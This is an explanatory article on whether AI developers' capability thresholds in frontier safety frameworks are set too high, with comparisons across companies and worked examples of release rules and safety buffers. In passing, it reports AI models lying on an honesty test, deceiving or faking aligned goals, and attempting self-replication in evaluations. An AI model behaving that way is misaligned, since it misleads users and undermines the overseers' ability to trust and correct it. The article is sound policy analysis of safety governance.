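# Are AI capability thresholds set too high for current models to trigger?

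## What is a capability threshold, and what are developers accused of?

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer's own rules call for stronger safeguards or a halt. The developer sets out those rules in a safety framework, a published policy that links particular dangers to particular protections. METR, a research group that tests AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first in September of that year. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds.

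With biological weapons, for example, the danger is that a model could help someone without specialist training make a known pathogen. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the threshold at a model that gives such a person meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI tests its models for this ability with automated evaluations that keep pace with frequent releases, and occasionally checks those evaluations with deeper studies. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must have safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) before releasing it to the public. An internal group of company leaders recommends what to do, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

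OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023 and the second version in April 2025. The current text has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI systems that speed up AI research. A model at High needs safeguards before release, while one at Critical needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

Until early 2026, Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, paired each threshold with required safeguards, grouped into numbered AI Safety Levels, and committed the company to pause if it could not meet them. Version 3.0 changed this arrangement in February 2026. The July 2026 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still lists thresholds, but beside each one it gives both what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should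 do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations alone.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels". For each route to severe harm that it can foresee, the company sets the level at the minimum abilities a model would need. Its tests include an alert threshold, which a model is meant to reach before the critical level. A corporate governance body must approve a written safety argument before general release.

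### The release rule

Stripped of detail, these frameworks share a rule. The developer holds back a release only if two things are true together: the model is at or above the threshold, and the required safeguards are missing. In symbols, with A for "at or above the threshold" and S for "the required safeguards are in place":

hold back = A ∧ ¬S

OpenAI's first framework followed the same logic but merged both conditions into a single score. The company graded the model with its safeguards on and barred release if the grade was still High. The two conditions can combine in four ways.

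| Has the model reached the threshold? | Are the required safeguards in place? | May the developer release it? |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |

Only the bottom row stops a release. Headroom is the distance between what the best current model can do and the next threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a threshold stands at 80 on some scale of ability and a developer's next three models score 30, 45 and 60. The developer can release all three, even with no safeguards. If the threshold were 40, the second and third models would need safeguards. With enough headroom, a framework permits every release regardless of safeguards, so the developer cannot break its own rule. Outsiders therefore can't learn from its record of compliance how it would behave once the rule restricted it.

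The permission is temporary, because a later model may score 85 and cross the threshold. How many releases the headroom allows depends on how fast models improve.

Whether a threshold constrains a developer depends on where it is set, but also on how strong the required safeguards are and who judges whether a model has exceeded it. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a case in which a low threshold was not enough. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework that barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test. The company held that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

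Even a developer acting in good faith will find it hard to judge whether a model has reached a threshold. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), point out that a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. In practice, condition A in the rule means "the developer has found that the model is at or above the threshold", and a model in the top row of the table can be dangerous without anyone knowing it.

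### The charge, and who makes it

Critics have called the thresholds too high for almost as long as the frameworks have existed. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a December 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, first called OpenAI's document good news for AI safety. A day later its author mostly withdrew the praise, adding that the High and Critical thresholds were "way too high" and that a system could plausibly kill everyone without reaching Critical in any category. On 21 December the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the document but wrote that "Critical thresholds seem too high, if you get this wrong all could be lost". He had the same doubt about the High threshold for autonomy. Another forum post, *OpenAI's preparedness framework*, was mostly friendly but shared his doubt about the High autonomy threshold.

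These critics compared the thresholds with the level of capability that would be dangerous, rather than with the models of the day. A threshold can be far above every existing model and still give early warning, as long as models would reach it well before the point of catastrophe. It can also be only one model generation away and come too late. The early reviews accused developers of setting thresholds too high to be safe, which is a separate accusation from setting them too high for current models to trigger.

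The version that combines them comes from Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog site AI Lab Watch. In February 2025, the week of the AI summit in Paris, he reviewed the frameworks that Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Amazon had just published. He wrote that a framework has four parts: thresholds, a way of testing for them, a planned response, and accountability. He then described a "maximally lazy" framework, "intended to look like an RSP without making the company do anything differently" (RSP, short for responsible scaling policy, is a common name for these frameworks). Its thresholds would be "vague or extremely high", its tests would be poor or unspecified, and its planned response would be only a promise to make things safe. He concluded that the new frameworks "are basically like that".

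He blamed some developers more than others. He called Anthropic's framework fine, with exceptions. He later conceded to a commenter that the example thresholds for misuse in xAI's draft looked "very reasonably low", and worried instead about whether determined users could get around the company's safeguards.

OpenAI's second framework drew a milder form of the complaint. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post, reported being "moderately worried about the thresholds", especially the one for cybersecurity. The company had also dropped its persuasion category, and Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, feared that this meant putting off dealing with dangers that were not yet severe "until too late". By 2026 the criticism had turned to the Critical level for AI self-improvement. One way to reach that level is to speed up AI progress to five times its 2024 pace for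 several months. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a LessWrong post, estimates that if "several" means six, about three years' worth of progress would occur before the threshold was triggered.

Hardly anyone alleges intent. Stein-Perlman comes closest, because his lazy framework is by definition intended to mislead, but he claims only a resemblance between texts and offers no evidence of what the drafters had in mind. Collman and his co-authors reviewed five frameworks in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to end in disaster by default, and found the frameworks' promises to halt close to "toothless". They think it no coincidence that companies under commercial pressure wrote documents with such gaps, but say they "can only guess" at the mixture of honest mistakes, habit, motivated reasoning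 and "cynical craft" behind them.

The MIRI review also doesn't accuse developers of setting thresholds too high for current models to trigger. It suggests that existing models may already have met Google DeepMind's first threshold for deceptive reasoning. If so, that threshold was low enough, and the error was in judging whether models had met it.

Others reject the idea of bad faith. The 2023 forum post that found OpenAI's thresholds far too high also said it was hard to imagine the document coming from people who weren't serious about safety. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a group that tracks broken safety promises, blames a system in which companies write their own rules and then grade themselves, and says the people involved are not negligent. She quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, on the "enormous amount of pressure" it created to declare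 that models lacked the relevant capabilities. Karnofsky added that he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. The pressure he describes is evidence against the simplest form of the charge, because a threshold far out of reach would create no pressure to deny that a model had reached it.

Several critics object to who judges the models, or to vague commitments, rather than to how high the thresholds are. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) calls for ways to hold developers responsible for how they classify their own models, particularly when they miss a danger. In *A Safety Promise Is Not a Safety Mechanism* (October 2026), Freese observed that the company that defines the threshold also decides whether a model has crossed it and pays the cost of stopping. A week later, in *The Threshold Problem*, she added that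 a threshold rests on a judgment about how much risk other people should bear, which no measurement can settle. *I read every major AI lab's safety plan*, a 2024 comparison of the three main frameworks, objects chiefly to vagueness and calls Anthropic's safeguards for releasing more dangerous models a "plan to make a plan".

### Four claims that evidence can test

Almost nobody offers proof of intent, so it is useful to treat the charge as four claims about what happened. Any of them could be true while the others are false.

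*Thresholds stood far above existing models.* The best evidence on this claim is how models performed on the relevant tests when the developer wrote the threshold. The further they were from passing, the stronger the claim. The date a model first crossed the threshold is weaker evidence, because a wide gap can close within two years. OpenAI gave the claim some support in April 2025, when it wrote that its evaluations had so far shown that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. By the company's own account, its releases up to that date belonged in the top half of the table. On the same page, OpenAI said it was "on the cusp" of systems that would be different.

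The claim that current models cannot trigger the thresholds is now false for at least one top-level threshold. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra met the Critical level for cybersecurity. It is still unclear how large the gap between models and thresholds was in earlier years, and whether it was a fault. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* describes the frameworks as "not intended to cover risks from existing systems", which would make some gap part of the design.

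*No framework has stopped a release.* One documented case of a developer withholding or delaying a model because its safeguards were not ready would refute this accusation. An absence of such cases is harder to interpret. A developer could release every model because it never reaches its thresholds, or because it reaches them with good safeguards built in time, which is how a framework should work. Distinguishing the two requires checking which safeguards the developer built, when, and whether it would have built them anyway. Some delays will also never become public.

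*Thresholds move when models approach them.* Evidence for this accusation would be a revision that raises, removes or reinterprets a threshold shortly before or after a model gets near it. Evidence against it would be a threshold that keeps its wording while a model crosses it, or a revision that makes the rule stricter. Timing alone proves little, because developers revise their policies so often that some revision will always fall close to some release. The changelog in Anthropic's policy, for example, lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The judgment therefore has to rest mostly on the direction of the change and the reasons the developer gives. OpenAI's case is still unfolding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting its framework after Astra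 neared the Critical level.

*Crossing a threshold changes little.* This can be true however low the threshold is. The accusation is stronger if the developer already had the required safeguards, or if it interprets its rules so that they do not apply. Gallagher gives an example from February 2026, when OpenAI classified its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. On her reading, the framework also required safeguards at that level against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were required only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics who examined the text found no ambiguity, and OpenAI had already released the model.

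Escape clauses also support the claim. OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its required safeguards, under certain conditions, if a competitor releases a comparable model without comparable protections. Measures that are new, burdensome and clearly tied to crossing a threshold would count against the claim, such as restricted access, slower release, tighter security or an actual halt. On paper, OpenAI's Critical level is the strictest test of whether a crossing leads to such measures, because the April 2025 version of the framework required the company to halt further development of any model that reached that level until the company had specified adequate safeguards.

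## How far above existing models were the thresholds set?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their first thresholds between September 2023 and May 2024, when GPT-4 and its rivals were the strongest models available. No model on the market at the time reached a threshold that would have restricted its release. The gap between the models and the thresholds varied by company and by type of danger.

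### A threshold its drafters expected to meet soon

Anthropic (2023) placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at AI Safety Level 2 and defined only one level above it, ASL-3. A model would need the stricter ASL-3 safeguards if it met either of two conditions. The first was that access to the model would "substantially increase the risk" of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with what that person could do using search engines and textbooks. The second was that the model showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help, which Anthropic defined as succeeding on at least half of a set of tasks.

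It listed five placeholder tasks. They included building a fake version of Anthropic's service to steal customers' access keys, and writing a program that spreads itself to unprotected machines. A human expert would need roughly two to eight hours for each task. A model passed a task by succeeding once in ten attempts, and it had to pass three of the five to reach the threshold.

Anthropic chose the 50% line to create a safety buffer, a margin between the test score that triggers action and the capability thought dangerous. It aimed for a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training scale that counts better methods as well as more computing power. It also promised to repeat the tests after every fourfold increase. Because that interval is smaller than the buffer, a model that scored just below the line should be tested again before it became dangerous.

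Anthropic thought it might reach this threshold soon. It wrote that the results for Claude 2 suggested "a real risk that the next generation of models could qualify", and that the ASL-3 requirements might begin to apply "in the next year or two".

Anthropic released the next generation, Claude 3, in March 2024. *Model Card Claude 3* describes how the largest version, Opus, did on the tests when Anthropic used a variant that refused fewer requests.

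Opus failed at least three of the five autonomy tasks. It completed an easier version of the fake-service task. It fine-tuned a small model but could not debug the training of the full-sized one.

For biology, Anthropic deliberately set the threshold low, so that crossing it would start an expert review. Opus would have crossed it if people below expert level had been over 25% more accurate on weapons-related questions with the model than with Google alone, or if the model had beaten Claude 2.1 by 25% on either of two question sets. Neither happened, and Anthropic described the gain in the human trial as minor.

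To reach the hacking threshold, a model had to succeed at least once in five tries on expert problems in two of six classes, and security researchers then had to find its work convincing. Opus scored 30% on one problem, but only after substantial hints, and the researchers were not concerned.

Opus was therefore below every threshold, though in places not by much. The tests may also have understated its ability. Opus did worse than its predecessor on some biological design tests, which Anthropic took as a sign that it had not drawn out everything the model could do. In an October 2024 review of the policy's first year, which is still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, and that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic thought the risk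 that it had seriously underestimated its models was low. If it had underestimated them, the models were closer to the thresholds than the published results implied.

### OpenAI's Medium level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats.

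- **Low:** the model is about as useful as a textbook or a search engine.
- **Medium:** it meaningfully helps people who are already experts to create a known threat.
- **High:** it enables an expert to develop a new threat, or gives enough help for anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, to create one.
- **Critical:** it enables an expert to develop something as dangerous as the worst known pathogens, enables anyone at all to create a known threat, or can carry out the whole process itself once connected to laboratory equipment.

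OpenAI called its thresholds "speculative". The document contained a sample scorecard with invented grades, but no measurement of how far GPT-4 was from any level. Six weeks later, OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), in which biology experts and students answered questions about making a biological threat. GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. (Uplift is how much better people perform a harmful task with a model than without it.) On that evidence, GPT-4 had barely reached Medium, if at all.

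Models soon reached Medium, but that level added no requirements beyond those at Low. The ban on release and the duty to harden security against theft started at High, and the ban on further development started at Critical.

Within about fourteen months, OpenAI had given the Medium rating in all four categories:

- **Persuasion, August 2024.** OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (a system card is the safety report that accompanies a model) put GPT-4o just over the line. Its articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than professional human writing, but they beat it in three of twelve comparisons.
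- **CBRN, September 2024.** The models were o1-preview and o1-mini, which METR cites as able to help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats.
- **Autonomy, January 2025.** OpenAI rated o3-mini Medium here, and in persuasion and CBRN as well.
- **Cybersecurity, February 2025.** OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* rated deep research, a web-browsing research tool, Medium in every category.

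OpenAI released all of these models. While the first framework was in effect, no published rating reached a level that would have required OpenAI to hold anything back.

The Medium rating did have some influence. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) reports that the company strengthened its safeguards because CBRN and persuasion had recently risen to Medium. OpenAI filtered dangerous material out of the training data, wrote new refusal rules, and stepped up its monitoring and suspension of users who broke its rules. After the deep research rating, it planned a simulated computer network for more realistic hacking tests. OpenAI had said from the start that it wanted graded levels so it could get ahead of a growing threat, since the safeguards for High would take time to build, and Medium did serve as that kind of early warning. But OpenAI took these measures voluntarily, and its own rule allowed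 it to release the models without them.

The distance from Medium to High is hard to judge from test scores, because the High threshold concerned what a beginner could make with a model's help. A model could write better answers than experts and still remain below it. OpenAI asked 46 biology experts to compare answers from o1, without its safety training, with answers that human experts had written using the internet. The biology experts preferred o1's answers for accuracy 75% of the time, and for ease of carrying out in a laboratory 80% of the time. OpenAI still rated the model Medium, because it thought a model could not replace the hands-on laboratory skill needed to make a biological weapon. Less than three months later, it wrote that several evaluations put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, which would cross the High threshold.

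The gap was wider at first in cybersecurity. OpenAI tested its models on capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text.

| Model | System card | School-level puzzles solved | University-level | Professional-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 19% | 0% | 1% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 46% | 13% | 13% |
| Deep research, without web browsing | February 2025 | 82% | 55% | 47% |

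The rows are only roughly comparable, since GPT-4o had ten attempts at each puzzle, the later models had twelve, and OpenAI changed some of the puzzles. The professional-level score rose from 1% to 47% in about half a year, but the rating moved only from Low to Medium. High required a model, without human help, to find valuable weaknesses in well-defended systems and show how to exploit them, or to carry out such an operation from a detailed plan. One route to Critical was to develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects", which was very far beyond a model that solved 1% of the professional puzzles. OpenAI pointed out that a puzzle is a single well-defined task with a known solution, while a real operation chains many steps together against people who are trying to stop it.

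The gap was similar for autonomy. GPT-4o scored zero in 100 trials of tasks that tested whether a model could set up and run copies of AI models by itself. The Critical level covered models that could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild". Even the High level, which Zvi had thought too high when the framework came out, required a model to do open-ended research tasks in a company's working code and take a significant step towards improving itself.

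In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels from its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the first under the new version, reports that neither model reached High in any category, and gives no grades below High.

### Thresholds derived from the harm

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, set seven critical capability levels that vary widely in difficulty. One is the ability to fully automate opportunistic cyberattacks on organisations with weak security. The company noted that people with limited expertise could already carry out such attacks by hand. Another is the ability to help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. The two levels for AI research are the ability to make algorithms improve about three times as fast at a leading laboratory and the ability to automate the entire research process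 at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

The framework contains no test scores, but Google DeepMind (2024) wrote when announcing it that the risks were "beyond the reach of present-day models". The company aimed to have the framework working by early 2025, which it expected to be "well before these risks materialize".

Google DeepMind openly acknowledged the gap between existing models and its thresholds, and it relied on that gap. In May 2024 the company was still designing its early-warning tests and had not decided which safeguards should apply at each threshold. If a model had reached a threshold that summer, the company would have had only its general commitment to pause, or to add further checks, until safeguards were ready.

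Another reason for the headroom is that the company set each level at the minimum abilities that severe harm would require, regardless of how existing models performed. If its analysis is right, a level that no model has reached is evidence that no model can yet cause that harm. Anyone who argues that such a level is too high therefore has to show that a weaker model would already be dangerous.

### Two designs from 2025

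Meta's February 2025 framework uses a more demanding test. As METR quotes it, Meta sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios it has identified, such as a small group with little skill carrying out complex biological work. If a model reaches the critical level and Meta cannot reduce the risk, it will stop developing the model.

The difficulty is the word "uniquely". Read literally, it requires that people could carry out the scenario with the model but not without it. If two companies each had a model capable of guiding a small group through making a pathogen, neither model would uniquely enable the attack, because the group could use the other one. The threshold would therefore become harder to meet as dangerous models became more common.

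Anthropic had foreseen this problem in 2023 and excluded other companies' language models from its comparison to avoid a "race to the bottom". OpenAI's 2025 framework deals with it by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021. Meta's test for its critical level, as worded, has no such fixed baseline. Its lower levels, High and Moderate, depend on uplift instead, so a model could reach High even if other models offered the same help. Read literally, the test makes the critical level very hard to reach, but this does not show that the whole framework is out of reach.

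Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, drew two lines for each danger in its 2025 framework. The yellow line is an early warning, and a model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. The red line marks a risk the laboratory considers intolerable, and crossing it calls for halting development or release.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which the laboratory published in July 2025, reports test results for recent models from several developers. No model had crossed a red line, and none had crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and some reasoning models had crossed it for self-replication and deception. The laboratory could not rule out that most models had crossed it for biological and chemical risks.

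The results look similar to OpenAI's from a few months earlier. Models crossed the lower line in several areas but did not reach the upper line in any. Unlike OpenAI's Medium threshold, a yellow line is supposed to have consequences when crossed, but the practical effect is limited because the laboratory has no power over the release of other developers' models.

### Headroom in months

Capability has no common scale, so no one can say that one threshold was twice as far above existing models as another. Time is a cruder measure but easier to compare. The table shows the time from when a developer first published a threshold to when it first treated a model as having reached it.

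| Threshold as first written | Published | First model treated as reaching it | Interval | What makes the interval inexact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medium (all four categories) | December 2023 | GPT-4o to deep research, August 2024 to February 2025 | 8 to 14 months | Little; OpenAI kept the same definitions throughout |
| OpenAI, High, CBRN | December 2023 | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | About 19 months | The 2025 text dropped the route through experts and new threats, and left out nuclear and radiological weapons |
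| Anthropic, ASL-3 | September 2023 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | About 20 months | By 2025 the misuse condition was specifically about helping people with basic technical training to make and use CBRN weapons |
| OpenAI, High, cybersecurity | December 2023 | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | About 26 months | OpenAI rewrote the definition in 2025 |
| OpenAI, Critical, cybersecurity | December 2023 | Astra, September 2026 | About 32½ months | The 2025 text asks for attacks on many hardened critical systems instead of all software |

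Both biological intervals end in a precautionary designation, meaning the developer decided to apply the safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. The actual crossing may have come later, or it may have come earlier, with a model whose full ability the tests missed.

Anthropic's 20 months cover only the weapons half of its original threshold, which was the subject of the May 2025 decision. By then the company had replaced the other half, a condition about self-copying, with thresholds for automating AI research. Google DeepMind is not in the table because its alerts are meant to go off before a model reaches a critical level, so their dates don't show when a model crossed one. It has also rewritten its biological levels since 2024.

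The table also leaves out every threshold that no model has triggered, which makes headroom look shorter than it was overall. For example, OpenAI's High level for persuasion required a model as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent". No model received that rating in the sixteen months before OpenAI removed the category.

### Which thresholds were remote?

Some thresholds were far above existing models when companies wrote them, including OpenAI's Critical levels and Google DeepMind's level for fully automated AI research. Meta's critical level probably was too, at least if read literally. The biological thresholds were much closer. Anthropic and OpenAI each designated a model under theirs within two years, and in early 2024 Anthropic was already running tests that Opus failed by modest margins.

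Developers still released many models in those two years. Between publishing its policy and applying ASL-3, Anthropic released Claude 2.1, Claude 3, Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7. OpenAI released everything from GPT-4o to o4-mini before it treated a model as High in biology. The critics are right that the frameworks permitted every release in that period, but this does not show that the developers designed them to do so.

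A very high top threshold matters less if a lower one restricts the developer first. Anthropic's policy had such a lower level, ASL-3. In OpenAI's cybersecurity category, however, models passed the Medium threshold in February 2025 without consequence, and no model met a binding threshold until a year later. The claim that thresholds are too high is strongest there, because hacking ability rose quickly during that year and the framework required no response.

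The criticism that thresholds were set too high is weakest where it implies that the companies hid this. Anthropic told readers in 2023 that its commitments "do not alter current uses of Claude", and its forecast that a model would meet a threshold in a year or two was accurate. Google DeepMind announced that its levels were beyond the reach of existing models. OpenAI was less forthcoming, since it called its thresholds speculative and gave no estimate of when a model might meet them. But it never hid that models rated Medium could be released, and the rule appears directly beneath the ratings on o3-mini's scorecard.

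## Why might a developer leave headroom on purpose?

The people who designed the first safety frameworks did not think the models of 2023 needed stricter safeguards, and they wrote rules that did not require any for those models. Their reasons support some headroom, but not an unlimited amount.

### Agreeing now about what to do later

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) sets out the main argument for leaving headroom. In an if-then commitment, the kind these frameworks contain, a developer promises to have protections in place once a model has a dangerous capability, and to delay if they are not ready. Karnofsky's example is a model that can coach an amateur through making a chemical or biological weapon. The amateur has a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to work with. The commitment takes effect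 once the model would give that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%.

People can accept this rule without agreeing on when such a model will arrive. Let p be someone's estimate of the probability that a model soon reaches the threshold, t the cost of testing for it, and C the cost of the safeguards. The expected cost of the commitment is then

t + pC

Someone who thinks the danger is decades away expects to pay for little beyond the tests. Someone who thinks it is imminent expects to pay most of the cost of the safeguards, but also expects them to prevent something far worse. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) makes the same argument, but adds that the tests must be accurate enough.

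The sceptics will accept the bargain only if the threshold leaves headroom above existing models. If a model had already crossed it, p would be 1, and they would immediately have to take on the burden of protecting against a danger they don't believe in.

Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the thinking behind these policies, was more guarded. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he wrote that the safest course in an ideal world would be to pause immediately. But he thought the current risk was low enough for companies to continue if they had a good plan for detecting and reacting to greater danger. He put the chance that Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at "well over 90%". That directly counters the criticism that the thresholds are too high to be safe, although it is one person's estimate about one company's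 threshold. He also thought that very good policies might cut the total risk tenfold but still leave it too high.

Neither man was neutral. Anthropic consulted Christiano on its first autonomy tests. Karnofsky disclosed in *We're Not Ready* that he is married to Anthropic's president and through her has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

The bargain offers little to people who think AI development is already too dangerous. Karnofsky concedes that no such framework is likely to be cautious enough for some of them. One commenter on Christiano's post objected that Anthropic's policy lets the company keep scaling up as long as its own staff and trustees judge the risk of catastrophe to be low.

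*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, questions whether developers who plan to act later will ever do so. It imagines a commitment written in 2020 to pause if an AI appeared to deceive people or faked having the right goals. Models have since done such things or come close, so the post concludes that companies should pause now. Nobody made that commitment, and it is easy to choose the conditions in hindsight. Still, people do get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them, which is a problem for anyone who proposes to wait, but also a good reason to write the conditions down early and in detail.

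### Safeguards cost money and take time

In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic expected that meeting the ASL-3 security standard would require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security. Under its first policy, Anthropic could release a model only after world-class experts had spent dozens of hours on each dangerous subject trying and failing to get harmful help from it. Safeguards also burden users. Karnofsky noted in 2024 that nobody knew how to make models reliably refuse harmful requests without making them refuse almost everything.

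Setting a threshold too low has the worst consequences for developers that publish their models' weights. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards, so a developer may be unable to openly release any model that crosses the threshold. If the threshold is too low, the public loses access to harmless models.

Headroom also gives a developer time to build safeguards. A developer that expects a model to reach the threshold in two years knows how long it has to improve its security and defences against misuse. Anthropic said that several of its teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3, as quoted in Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper.

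In February 2026, Anthropic described its original policy as "an internal forcing function". It had hoped that making safeguards a condition of training and launching new models would push a growing organisation to build those safeguards faster, and it judged that this had worked. To comply with ASL-3, it had developed increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own policy, and nobody can know what it would have built without it, but it did build the classifiers and put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025.

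This argument also limits how much headroom a developer can justify. A distant deadline puts no pressure on anyone, so developers should set the threshold at a level they expect to reach in about the time it takes to build the safeguards, with some allowance for surprises. Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold, which the company expected to meet within a year or two, fits. OpenAI's original Critical threshold for cybersecurity is harder to defend on these grounds, although the safeguards for a model that capable would probably take the longest to build.

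### Deciding what counts as dangerous

If safeguards should wait for real danger, someone has to define that danger. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance on this, *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), compares four kinds of threshold. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI.

| Kind of threshold | What the developer measures | Advantage | Drawback |
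|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Computing power used in training | Easy to measure | Catches large harmless models and misses small dangerous ones |
| Capability | What the model can do | Closer to the harm than compute, and easier to measure than risk | Leaves out how people will use the model |
| Outcome | Whether the model could uniquely enable a specific harmful scenario | Starts from the harm itself | Realistic scenarios are hard to define and test |
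| Risk | How likely and how severe the harm is | The most direct | Nobody can yet estimate it reliably |

Aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data on past failures and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have no comparable record, so the Forum regards capability thresholds as a workable compromise, and most companies use them.

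A second brief, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), found that six companies had written slightly different versions of the same biological threshold. A model reaches it by giving people with limited scientific training "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, depending on the company, to obtain, make or use a biological threat, compared with other available resources. The Forum acknowledges that developers must judge for themselves what these words mean.

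Headroom can differ between companies even when their thresholds are worded the same way. A developer that considers a 50% improvement in novices' success significant will reach the threshold sooner than one that waits for a threefold improvement. The Forum suggested that the industry agree on a definition, but did not offer one. It was also unsure which combination of test results would show that a model had crossed the threshold.

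### How a safety buffer works

Developers train models in large steps, and thorough tests take time. A model can be safely below a dangerous level at one test and well past it at the next. Anthropic's sixfold buffer and fourfold testing interval were meant to prevent this, in four steps:

1. Estimate the level at which a model would become dangerous.
2. Design the tests to trigger at one-sixth of that level, measured in effective compute.
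3. Test again after every fourfold increase, before a model can outgrow the buffer.
4. When a test triggers, switch on the safeguards, or stop training if they are not ready.

Suppose models become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the tests trigger at 100.

| Test | Effective compute | Result with the buffer | Result if the tests triggered only at 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
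| First | 24 | Continue | Continue |
| Second | 96 | Continue | Continue |
| Third | 384 | Safeguards or pause | Continue |
| Fourth | 1,536 | Not reached without safeguards | Triggers, but the model is already 2.5 times past the danger |

The worst case is a model that scores just under 100, because the developer may not test it again until it scores almost 400. Even then, its score could grow by another factor of 1.5 before the model became dangerous. In general, if the buffer is b and the testing interval is k, the margin left in the worst case is b/k. Anthropic's buffer of 6 and interval of 4 left a margin of 1.5, which gave it some room to keep training while it ran the tests.

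Google DeepMind's first framework left less room. Albergotti (2024), in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, reported that the company would test again after every sixfold increase in compute. According to a critical summary, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, the buffer was also at least sixfold. If it was exactly sixfold, b/k equals 1, and a model just under 100 at one test could be just under 600 at the next, with no margin for error.

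Developers can improve a model without more computing power by finding better prompts, tools and fine-tuning methods. Both companies therefore planned to repeat the tests after three months of such work.

A buffer makes the rules apply sooner. In the example, the dangerous level is 25 times the model's 24 units, but the level that triggers action is only about four times that amount. A developer that defends its thresholds by citing a buffer is therefore committing itself to less headroom.

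Anthropic also planned to pause training and investigate if a test triggered before the safeguards were ready. If the test had been too cautious, the company could write a new one, update its policy and continue. If the model was close to the dangerous level, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed that level, the company would lock down the weights and senior staff would consider deleting them.

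### How the sixfold buffer fared

The buffer lasted about a year. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not built one domain's tests around the buffer, and explained that it lacked techniques to predict a buffer with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The company thought this posed minimal risk as long as capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need proper quantitative predictions later.

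The policy Anthropic published that month no longer specified the size of the buffer. Anthropic wrote in its changelog that the science of testing was not mature enough to set one precisely. The company kept the fourfold compute interval between tests but lengthened the time interval from three months to six, because the shorter deadline had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly.

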